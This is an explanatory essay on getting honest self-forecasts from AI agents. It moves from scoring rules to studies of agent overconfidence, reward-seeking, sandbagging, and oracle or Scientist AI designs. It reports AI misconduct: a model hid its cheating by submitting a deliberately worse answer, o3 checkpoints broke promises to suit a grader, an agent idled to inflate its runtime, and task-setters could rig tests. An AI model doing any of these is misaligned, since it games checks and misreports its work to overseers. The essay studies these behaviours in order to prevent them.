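The head of support can restore honest forecasting by paying the agent in chances to win a prize. Braverman and Oshri discuss a rule of this type by Hossain and Okui. It works whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk, and it did better than the quadratic rule in tests. For the ticket agent, 6,400 points could become a 64% chance of a fixed bonus. If the agent forecast 60 and still made its best effort, its average chance would fall to 60%. The agent either wins the bonus or doesn't, so even the most cautious agent prefers the higher chance.

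The assumption that one number captures everything the principal wants is harder to work around. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when an agent divides its effort between several tasks, strong rewards for the ones the principal can measure draw effort away from the rest. For a support agent, the rest might include reporting the software fault behind a common complaint. IBM tried to allow for this by including work quality and the reuse of existing software in its Blue Sheets, but the quality scores were self-assessments. If the head of support can't measure such things, a weaker reward for tickets may be better, even if it makes the agent less careful about its forecasts.

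The formulas also treat each week separately. The score 2YF − F² contains no target for the principal to raise, but a head of support who cut the rate per point after a good month would bring back the ratchet effect. The agent would then have a reason to forecast low and close fewer tickets, and both numbers would understate how many it could close.

Finally, a limit on the agent's outside gains is useful only if the principal can estimate it. If the head of support knows only that the second queue is worth at most 400 points to the agent, the forecast could be off by as much as 20 tickets, the difference between the agent's best week and its average. Making each point worth four times as much would halve the possible error but quadruple the scheme's cost. A principal with no idea what else the agent stands to gain can't tell how large the payments would need to be.

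## Language models that predict their own success

The payment formulas in the last section work only if the agent can forecast its own results and its behaviour follows its reward. Most software agents now run on language models, programs that learn first from huge amounts of text and then from rewards for completing tasks. Researchers have begun asking these agents to predict whether they will succeed, how long they will take and how much they will cost.

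### How well agents forecast their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software-repair tasks to agents running on three leading models of late 2025. Separate runs of the same models then estimated the chance that each repair would work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate three-quarters of the way through | Average estimate after seeing the finished repair |
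|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Before any work began, Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%. Opus's estimates fell sharply as the work went on, but they fell slightly further on tasks it eventually solved than on tasks it failed.

A head of support could correct a steady bias like this one. With GPT's estimates, a simple statistical rescaling almost eliminated the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. But forecasting 35% for every task would also leave no average gap, and it wouldn't help anyone choose which repairs to trust. GPT's estimates were only slightly more useful than that. Given one repair that worked and one that failed, GPT gave the working one a higher estimate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and rescaling can't improve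 that ranking.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart, except within the Claude family. In one test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a smaller, untrained agent completed about a fifth of its tasks but put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every one.

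Agents usually overestimate how long they will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that estimates made before a task were four to seven times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that newer agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, still tended to overestimate.

Errors in cost forecasts go the other way. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that token use on the same task can differ by a factor of 30 between runs, so even a very good forecaster would often be far off. *BAGEN* (2026) has agents give a range instead of a single number partway through a task, or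 answer "impossible" if they expect to run out of budget.

### Honest error or strategy?

These errors look more like poor self-knowledge than misreporting for gain. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the run that made the estimate did not do the repair, so it could not change the outcome to suit its forecast. The errors also don't fit a single motive. The agents overstate their running time, which would make their forecasts easier to beat, but an agent with that aim would also understate its chance of success. They overstate their chance of success and understate their cost, which would help them win work, but an agent with that aim would also promise to finish quickly.

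Barkan and colleagues also checked whether models act on the confidence they report. They offered each model nine coding jobs, one at a time, with a simulated payment of $1 for success and a penalty of $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and roughly broke even. The models' choices were broadly consistent with the chances of success they had stated. A model that was exaggerating on purpose would have stated a high chance of success and then declined the jobs it expected to fail.

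Many models turned down more jobs than their stated confidence alone would explain, which suggests some aversion to risk. A risk-averse agent might forecast low for the same reason as the students who chose easier targets when the bonus seemed riskier. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment, so models that can think before choosing may behave differently.

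Overconfidence can also hide a sandbagged forecast, so an accurate record doesn't prove that an agent is reporting what it believes. Suppose the ticket agent wrongly believes that it averages 95 tickets a week and subtracts 15 to make its bonus safer. It will forecast 80, which is its true average. If the developer then corrects the overconfidence without changing the bonus, the forecast will drop to 65.

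### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers often train models with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing or by sounding certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead had a model answer and then state its confidence that the answer was right. They subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the correctness score.

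Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and the model honestly reports p.

1. The point for correctness is worth p on average.
2. The squared error costs p(1 − p) on average, as it did for the colleague forecasting the ticket agent's results.
3. The difference is p − p(1 − p), which equals p².

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The formula is the same as the ticket agent's score, 2YF − F², with Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model therefore can't gain by giving a worse answer on purpose to match a low forecast.

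This protection depends on the weight given to the confidence error. If a model deliberately answers wrong and reports zero confidence, its forecast is perfect and it receives exactly 0 under each of the rewards below.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus three times squared error | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
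| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

If the squared error counts three times as much, an honest answer earns p − 3p(1 − p), or p(3p − 2). This is negative when p is below two-thirds, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose. To rule this out, the squared error must not count more than the point for correctness.

The logarithmic score has the same problem for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness can make the problem very small but can't eliminate it, because the penalty for being right after reporting almost no confidence has no limit. With ten points for a right answer, a deliberately wrong answer would score better only if the honest answer had less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

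Even the safe version gives a model less reason to attempt hard questions. Suppose a developer deducts 0.1 points for the computing time of a serious attempt. Before that deduction, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points under the ordinary reward, but only 0.09 when the reward also scores confidence. Under the second reward, the model would do better to give up immediately and report zero confidence. Damani and colleagues' formula has no such deduction, but a developer trying to save money might add one.

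### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested these rewards on a small language model, using questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

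| What the reward included | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0.00 |

The joint reward made the model's confidence much more accurate. On mathematics problems, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of correct answers. Across six other sets of unfamiliar questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

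The last row of the table shows the conflict in a language model most clearly. The researchers further trained the model that had learned to answer 63% of the questions correctly, this time rewarding only the accuracy of its confidence. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its forecasting record was perfect because it had stopped trying to answer correctly, like the ticket agent that forecasts 60 and stops there.

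The logarithmic score caused a similar collapse in a simpler task. The model saw a few draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the squared error, it was right 34% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence and was never right. The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on the paragraph questions, although the formula would have rewarded one on the hardest of them. One possible reason is that the instructions for the simple task told the model it could give an invalid answer with zero confidence, whereas on the paragraph questions it would have had to discover this itself.

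The researchers also found a way to reward the model only for accurate confidence without ruining its answers. They applied the reward to the text where the model assessed its answer and stated its confidence, but not to the text where it worked out the answer. The model then answered 62.0% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.08. A separate model that learned to judge the answers did about as well on these questions, with a calibration error of 0.07. In both cases, the reward for accurate confidence no longer affected how the model worked out its answers. The next section examines this separation.

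### Models that set their own tasks

A model that writes its own exercises comes close to setting its own target. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to invent programming puzzles and then solve them, and checked the answers by running the code. When solving, the model gets one point for each correct answer. When setting puzzles, it gets 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail. This is meant to produce puzzles that are hard enough to learn from but still solvable.

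The model can't raise its total reward by deliberately failing its own puzzles if the task-setter's and solver's rewards count equally. Suppose it could get four of eight attempts right but deliberately gets only one right. The task-setter's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.875, while the solver's average falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so the total is 1 either way. Absolute Zero also deducts half a point for each wrong answer, so the total falls from 0.75 to about 0.56. With this deduction, failing would raise the total only if the task-setter's reward counted for more than one and a half times as much as the solver's.

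Training keeps the two rewards separate. It judges each attempt by its own reward, compared with those of other attempts in the same role, so a wrong answer always counts against the solver. The results also show no sign of deliberate failure. For one coding model, this training raised the average score on outside tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The separation could still fail if a developer repeatedly kept whichever models received the highest rewards as task-setters. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection can favour behaviour that the ordinary training signal doesn't reward.

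Other systems separate the roles differently. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a system called R-Zero holds the solver fixed while the task-setter learns, then does the reverse. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) makes the two roles opponents in a game, although one model plays both. Opponents have no reason to fail for each other's benefit, but the task-setter still has a reason to make the solver fail.

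The task-setter has easier ways to cheat than the solver does. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a system in which a model plants bugs in software and then tries to fix them. With eight attempts at each bug, the task-setter's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. If the task-setter can write the tests that check each repair, it could add one that passes at random 20% of the time. It would then get the highest possible average reward whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing. A task-setter with less freedom could keep setting multiplication problems, making them longer as needed to hold the success rate at the most rewarding level.

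These strategies are theoretical, but they show that a task-setter rewarded for a particular success rate can produce that rate by controlling the task instead of by judging what would be useful to learn. R-Zero rewards uncertainty even more directly. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero's task-setter receives the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts agree on the most common answer, so a question that makes the solver guess between two answers receives the maximum reward.

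The task-setter can also lose its useful signal when the solver becomes too consistent. This happened in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), where one training method produced a solver that solved most problems either every time or never. *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the task-setter's reward on how its tasks change the solver. That is closer to what a developer wants, but any reward for improvement has to avoid the problem of the schools whose bonuses depended on beating earlier scores, because a solver that shared in the reward could gain by performing badly at first.

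### Do models work for the reward?

A model's forecasts are harder to trust if it works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing what models believed about their graders.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Since the copies differed only in what they had learned from the documents, a difference in how often they broke the promise would show how much those beliefs mattered.

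The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. Sensitivity to the grader therefore grew during training, and it also rose on average across a set of coding tests. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

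This is good evidence that some models change their behaviour to suit a grader, even when that means breaking their word. A model like the late o3 version might well give low forecasts if it believed that its grader gave extra reward for beating them. But the study didn't test forecasts, and the models it took from the o3 run were not the version that OpenAI released. Some models also recognised similar tests as tests, and chose what users wanted because they expected the graders to reward that choice. A model that seems indifferent to its grader may therefore be responding to what it thinks the test rewards.

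### Measured cases of holding back

Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model held back and stated why, but it was hiding its cheating rather than trying to keep a future target low. One case is also little evidence of how often this happens.

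Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, modelled an agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous abilities. If its total score reaches a limit, the developer shuts it down or retrains it. Otherwise, it goes on to earn more rewards without supervision. In their simulation, the agent's best action scores about 78 points on average and its safest about 2. With a limit of 200, the agent has to switch to the safest action almost at once, while with a limit of 1,000 it can use its best action for the first five to ten tests before switching to lower-scoring ones.

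This is close to the ratchet effect, since a good result now reduces the agent's later rewards. The simulation used an ideal planner, not a language model, so it shows when holding back would benefit the agent but not whether real models do it. Dyer and colleagues also review experiments on real models. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on other tests. Tice and colleagues found that small random changes to a model's internal settings could improve its scores if experimenters had instructed or trained it to hold back. Both results concern what models can do, not what they choose to do without prompting.

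An overconfident model will find it hard to underperform on purpose by the right amount. Suppose a model believes it can solve 90 of 100 problems, can actually solve 60, and wants to score 45. If it tries a random half of the problems and deliberately fails the rest, it will score about 30. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss their intended scores by enough for evaluators to notice. Overconfidence wouldn't protect the support desk, because the ticket agent can count its closed tickets and stop at the number it wants.

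A failure that looks like sabotage can be accidental. One version of the model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics often found the right answer to an unrelated question while reasoning, then wrote a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding one line to the instructions, telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there, recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers concluded that the model had picked up the habit from training on so many numerical answers.

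An agent can also meet a target without doing the work that the target implies. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Fable 5.1, which mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, did so in only 4%. But in 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept, so the length of the run overstated how long it had worked.

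### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested a language-model agent whose own forecast set its target. *AgentTime* comes closest in some ways, but it asked for forecasts in one set of runs and gave agents a required duration in another. Barkan and colleagues asked for a forecast before each job, but rewarded success regardless of the forecast. Damani and colleagues rewarded a match between forecast and result, and found that training for the match alone ruined the model's performance on the task. However, their model stated its confidence after answering, so it never had to reach a level of performance it had announced in advance.

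The method of Højmark and colleagues could fill this gap. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents implying that its grader gives a bonus for reaching the forecast, and another on documents implying that the grader gives a fixed reward for each ticket. They would then ask each copy how many tickets it expected to close, and give both the same queue. A lower forecast from the first copy would suggest sandbagging, and fewer tickets closed by that copy would suggest holding back. Since both copies would start with the same overconfidence, the difference between them would be more informative than the accuracy of either one.

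## Forecasters with no stake in the outcome

To use a payment formula, a principal must know roughly how hard the work is for the agent and what else the agent might gain from its forecast. A principal who doesn't know these things can get the forecast from someone else, as Britain did when it moved the official economic forecast out of the Treasury. On the support desk, the ticket agent would go on closing tickets, and a second program, the forecaster, would give the head of support the expected number.

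### Four things to keep apart

Adding a second program doesn't by itself separate forecasting from acting. The two programs may still share a reward, a training signal, a means of action, memory, or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Sharing any of these can bring the old problems back.

If the head of support rewards both programs whenever the agent reaches the forecast, the forecaster gains by forecasting 60, just as the agent did. The two programs don't have to collude, because each does best with a low forecast.

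Separate rewards may not be enough if the forecaster's training links it to the agent's behaviour. Suppose only the agent earns the bonus, and it stops work once it reaches the forecast. The developer tries several forecasters for a few months each and keeps the most accurate. The developer will keep a forecaster that always predicts 60, which the agent reaches every week, over one that always predicts 80, which the agent misses in hard weeks.

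The forecaster may also be able to influence the outcome. If it decides which tickets go to the agent, it can send only the simple requests. This makes the weekly total easy to predict, but the desk handles ten fewer tickets a week.

Finally, one model may both forecast and act. Training it to forecast accurately can then change how it does the task, as with the model that gave up answering when Damani and colleagues rewarded only its confidence. Careful training, such as their method of rewarding only the self-assessment, can reduce this risk. A forecast can also leak more simply, through shared memory. If the forecaster saves "60" in a file that the agent reads, an agent that has learned to make forecasts come true can stop at 60.

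Separation also has a drawback, because the agent may know things the forecaster doesn't. If the agent has seen from Monday's queue that it will close 95 tickets, a forecaster without access to the queue will still predict 80. The head of support can let the forecaster see the queue and the agent's past results. Letting the forecaster rely on the agent's own estimate is riskier, since an agent judged against the forecast has a reason to estimate low.

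### A forecast that makes a harmless target

Many AI systems are already trained with a separate forecaster. In actor-critic learning, a critic predicts reward and an actor chooses actions. Training makes an action more likely if it earns more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it earns less. The critic's prediction, known as a baseline, is therefore both a forecast and a target, but it doesn't give the actor a reason to underperform.

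Suppose the ticket agent has just closed its 60th ticket. It can stop there or carry on and finish with 80. Let b be the baseline.

1. If the probability of carrying on rises by one percentage point, the probability of stopping falls by one point.
2. Training therefore pushes the agent towards carrying on with a strength of (80 − b) − (60 − b).
3. The baseline cancels out, leaving a push of 20 whatever b is.

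*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives the general proof. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so any changes in them add up to zero, and a baseline that is the same for every action therefore has no effect on the average. A baseline that varies between actions may affect it.

A developer has to estimate the push from single attempts, and a baseline can make those estimates less noisy. Each estimate is the surplus divided by the probability of the action taken, with a minus sign for stopping. Suppose the agent carries on half the time. With a baseline of zero, the estimate is 160 when it carries on and −120 when it stops. These average 20, but a few unlucky attempts could push training the wrong way. With a baseline of 70, the estimate is 20 every time.

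Now suppose the agent reports its own baseline on Monday, and the developer trains it on its total minus that baseline. The report is then one of the actions that training shapes. Lowering the reported baseline by one ticket raises the agent's surplus by one, so training pushes the reported baseline as low as it can go.

A self-reported baseline corrupts the agent's forecast but not its effort. When the agent decides whether to stop, its report is already fixed, so the report cancels out like any other baseline. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) proves a related result for actions with several parts, where the baseline for one part can depend on the other parts without biasing the training.

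To get an honest report, the developer can train the report only on its accuracy and the work only on the surplus, which in effect makes the report a critic. If the reward for accuracy also trains the work, the agent will again learn to stop working once it meets its forecast.

Real critics also make errors. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that developers have to estimate the surplus, and that learning this estimate usually introduces some bias. If a developer trains the ticket agent on Wednesday, using the critic's estimate for the rest of the week instead of Friday's total, a bad estimate can reinforce the wrong behavior. The protection also ends if someone shows the agent the critic's estimate and gives it a fixed bonus for reaching it.

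### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A critic's forecast is used only in training, but the head of support wants a forecast that people can read, and reading it may change what they do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to stop a forecaster from exploiting this influence. They assumed that an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, might be clever enough to manipulate its readers, and designed a reward that it could not increase by doing so.

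Suppose the head of support asks such an oracle for the chance that the desk will clear its backlog by Friday.

1. The oracle writes down a probability.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Say the draw hides one answer in a hundred.
3. If people are going to see the answer, the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. On Friday an automatic system checks the backlog and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

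The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no effect on the staff, so its best answer is the chance of clearing the backlog if nobody reads the forecast. It is called a counterfactual oracle because it usually describes a situation that doesn't arise. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the oracle has no incentive to steer the outcome because what happens in the actual world doesn't affect its reward.

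In the earlier backlog example, announcing a probability p made the chance of success 0.3 + 0.5p, and the forecaster scored best by announcing 100%. Suppose the desk succeeds half the time when it hears no forecast. The counterfactual oracle will then forecast 50% instead of exaggerating. But once the staff read that forecast, the chance of success becomes 55%. Only a forecast of 60% would have been accurate once announced.

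Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 with no published prediction therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

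A counterfactual oracle therefore can't predict what will happen once people have read its answer, which is what the head of support needs for staffing. It is better suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. If the oracle predicts that the desk will probably miss Friday's deadline unless someone acts, the head of support can bring in more people, and the oracle isn't penalized if the desk then meets the deadline.

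Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. If the desk asks one question a week and the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback about once every two years. The desk can speed this up by asking many questions under the same draw. It also needs an automatic way to check every answer. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must test the treatment even when the draw has hidden the oracle's answer, or the answer can't be scored.

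When the draw hides an answer, the desk has to work without it. If the first oracle expected the desk to ask a second oracle the same question instead, it would predict a week in which the staff read the second one's forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the model of the world that the oracle plans with, so no real answer has to be hidden. The quality of the answers then depends on how well that model represents a world without them.

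None of this would help if the ticket agent were forecasting its own total. In the hidden weeks, it could still forecast 60, stop at 60 and get a perfect score. Hiding the forecast only prevents it from influencing people who would otherwise read it, so the forecaster must have no other way to affect the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a simpler oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. The list limits how the oracle can influence its readers, but people always see its answer before the system scores it, so the answer can still affect the outcome. If the oracle has to name next week's best-performing share, people may buy the share it names and make the answer true.

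### Scientist AI

A counterfactual oracle can still have the goal of getting a high reward; its design only prevents manipulation from increasing that reward. LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes Scientist AI, a forecaster trained in a way that doesn't give it this goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest version of the proposal.

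The central model, called the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from combining all the evidence in a fixed dataset with starting assumptions that favour simple explanations of how the world works. The target can be wrong because the evidence may be incomplete, but it contains no preference about what should happen.

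The dataset distinguishes facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts, while almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said. On the support desk, the log of closed tickets could count as a measurement, but the agent's Monday forecast would be recorded only as "the agent wrote 60". The Predictor would then have to estimate separately whether 60 was the agent's best-effort result, since the agent might have written it to earn a bonus for beating the forecast.

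The most important requirement here is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the model's own deployed outputs. Developers may not reward or penalise a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, or use those effects to choose between versions. They therefore can't try several forecasters on the support desk and keep the most accurate, though they can still compare versions by how well they fit the fixed dataset.

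The requirement also has a mathematical form, which addresses steering that an accuracy check would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. Its chance of going up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in this range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore drive the number towards 10 without giving a wrong probability, by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10.

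In this example, up and down are mirror images, and the evidence favours neither. Bengio and colleagues require training to treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. A Predictor that is itself symmetric can't drive the number to 10 from every starting point. If it pushes upwards at 5, it has to push downwards just as hard at −5, which takes the number away from 10. It could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. A real Predictor may lack even this limited protection, because the paper requires symmetry only of the training process, and a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

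### Deciding what to announce

The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, or it would be no more useful for staffing than the counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating each released answer as an intervention, an outside change to the world. Other code can query the Predictor for the chance of clearing the backlog if the system announced that the chance was 80%. The correct answer in this example is 70%. The hypothetical announcement can change the Predictor's estimate of what will happen on Friday, but not its estimate of how many tickets arrived last week. No training signal passes back to the Predictor through the announcement.

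The surrounding code, called the scaffold, can try different announcements and look for a fixed point. Here it would find 60% and announce that. When there are several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, the paper's design has the scaffold choose between them instead of the Predictor. The scaffold follows explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the announcement with the lowest predicted risk of a bank run.

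If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can announce the number closest to the chance that results from announcing it. In the second-shift example, the chance was 90% after an announcement below 50% and 40% after any other, so announcing 50% gives the smallest error, ten points. A lower announcement would bring in the second shift and might give the desk a better result, but choosing it for that reason would sacrifice accuracy.

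Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also runs a check called the guardrail. The Predictor estimates the chance of a harm the designers defined in advance, both if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

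The guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is safer than giving it. That is reasonable for a toxin recipe but not for a flood warning, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer could cause harm need a separate analysis. Small risks can also add up across answers. If 100 answers each multiplied the odds of the same harm by 1.05, the final odds would be about 130 times the original, even though each answer might pass the check. A designer would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

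### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that underestimated harm could let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with never answering. They then prove a bound on the probability that training produces one:

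probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a group. After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C × R, so the share across all groups is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

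The bound is useful only if both numbers are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 bad messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

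This estimate is meant as an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly believed flattery never harms anyone might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one belief. If this error were as common as any single mistake, R would be close to 1%. The paper acknowledges that the estimate can fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which the training target allows a lot of variation.

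The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect but doesn't prove that the limit is low. Nobody can compute C or R directly for a realistic system. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

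The wider safety case also requires that the training target be safe with the guardrail in place, and that neither the data nor the starting assumptions be rigged to cause harm. Readers who doubt the argument about C can rely on a weaker result in the paper, which is that with enough computing power, the Predictor approaches its target and the system becomes as safe as that target. This result gives no assurance about a Predictor that is not yet close to its target.

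The bound doesn't cover the ticket agent's simplest distortion, because always forecasting five tickets too few is one small error rather than thousands of coordinated ones. The defences against it are a training target that penalises the error and the absence of any reward for making it.

### Can agency come back?

A Predictor with no stake in the outcome can still become part of an agent. Suppose the scaffold drafts ten replies to each customer, has the Predictor estimate which is most likely to get the ticket closed, and sends that one. The whole system now pursues closed tickets, so it will choose a reply that makes the customer give up over one that solves the problem if the first is more likely to close the ticket.

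Commenters raised this objection to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a summary of an earlier Scientist AI paper. One argued that an oracle can easily become an agent by accident once its answers regularly affect the world. Another replied that people worry about agents because an agent chooses its outputs to bring about some result, and so changes them according to how people will respond, whereas an oracle gives the answer it judges to be true, whatever people do with it. The second commenter set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, where the true answer depends on how people respond. Scientist AI needs rules for choosing among fixed points in those cases.

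Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. They aim to put the system's goals in code that people can inspect. This would be an improvement on the support desk. The head of support could read and change the rule "send the reply most likely to close the ticket", and a Predictor asked for the weekly total would still have no incentive to forecast 60.

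Keeping goals in the code may be difficult. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, as developers train current agents' models on the results of their actions, decisions that once sat in the surrounding code move into the model. Training a Predictor this way would break the requirement of consequence-invariance. The paper also warns that a system that can only advise may still control events by shaping what people believe, and that people may stop checking its advice. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the Predictor with partly independent checks. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, but it would not be the only safeguard.

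The Predictor could also develop goals of its own during training, even though no signal rewarded them. AI researchers call such a hidden goal-seeking process an inner optimiser. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which their bound is meant to make unlikely. They concede that a Predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so its explanations may be incomplete.

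One commenter thought a very capable system might find several models of the world that all fit the data, and choose among them to influence people without anyone noticing. The training target doesn't allow such a choice, because it averages over all the models with weights fixed by the data and the starting assumptions. But a real Predictor only approximates that average, so this reply is strongest for a system with far more computing power than anyone will have.

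The same discussion included a more general argument for the approach, that systems trained on long-term results in the world seem much more likely to become agents than systems trained directly on their answers. This is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that systems trained on their answers may need more computing power to reach the same ability, which may itself make agency more likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues are another reason for caution, because a system meant to consider only its immediate reward still learned to help itself later. That system learned from data its own actions had produced. Training on a fixed dataset prevents this within a single training run.

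### When yesterday's forecasts become data

The dataset is fixed for only one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after a Predictor's answers and add those records to the next Predictor's dataset, so the effects of old forecasts can shape new ones. They argue that this gives the current Predictor no reason to influence later data, because its own training never rewards it for doing so.

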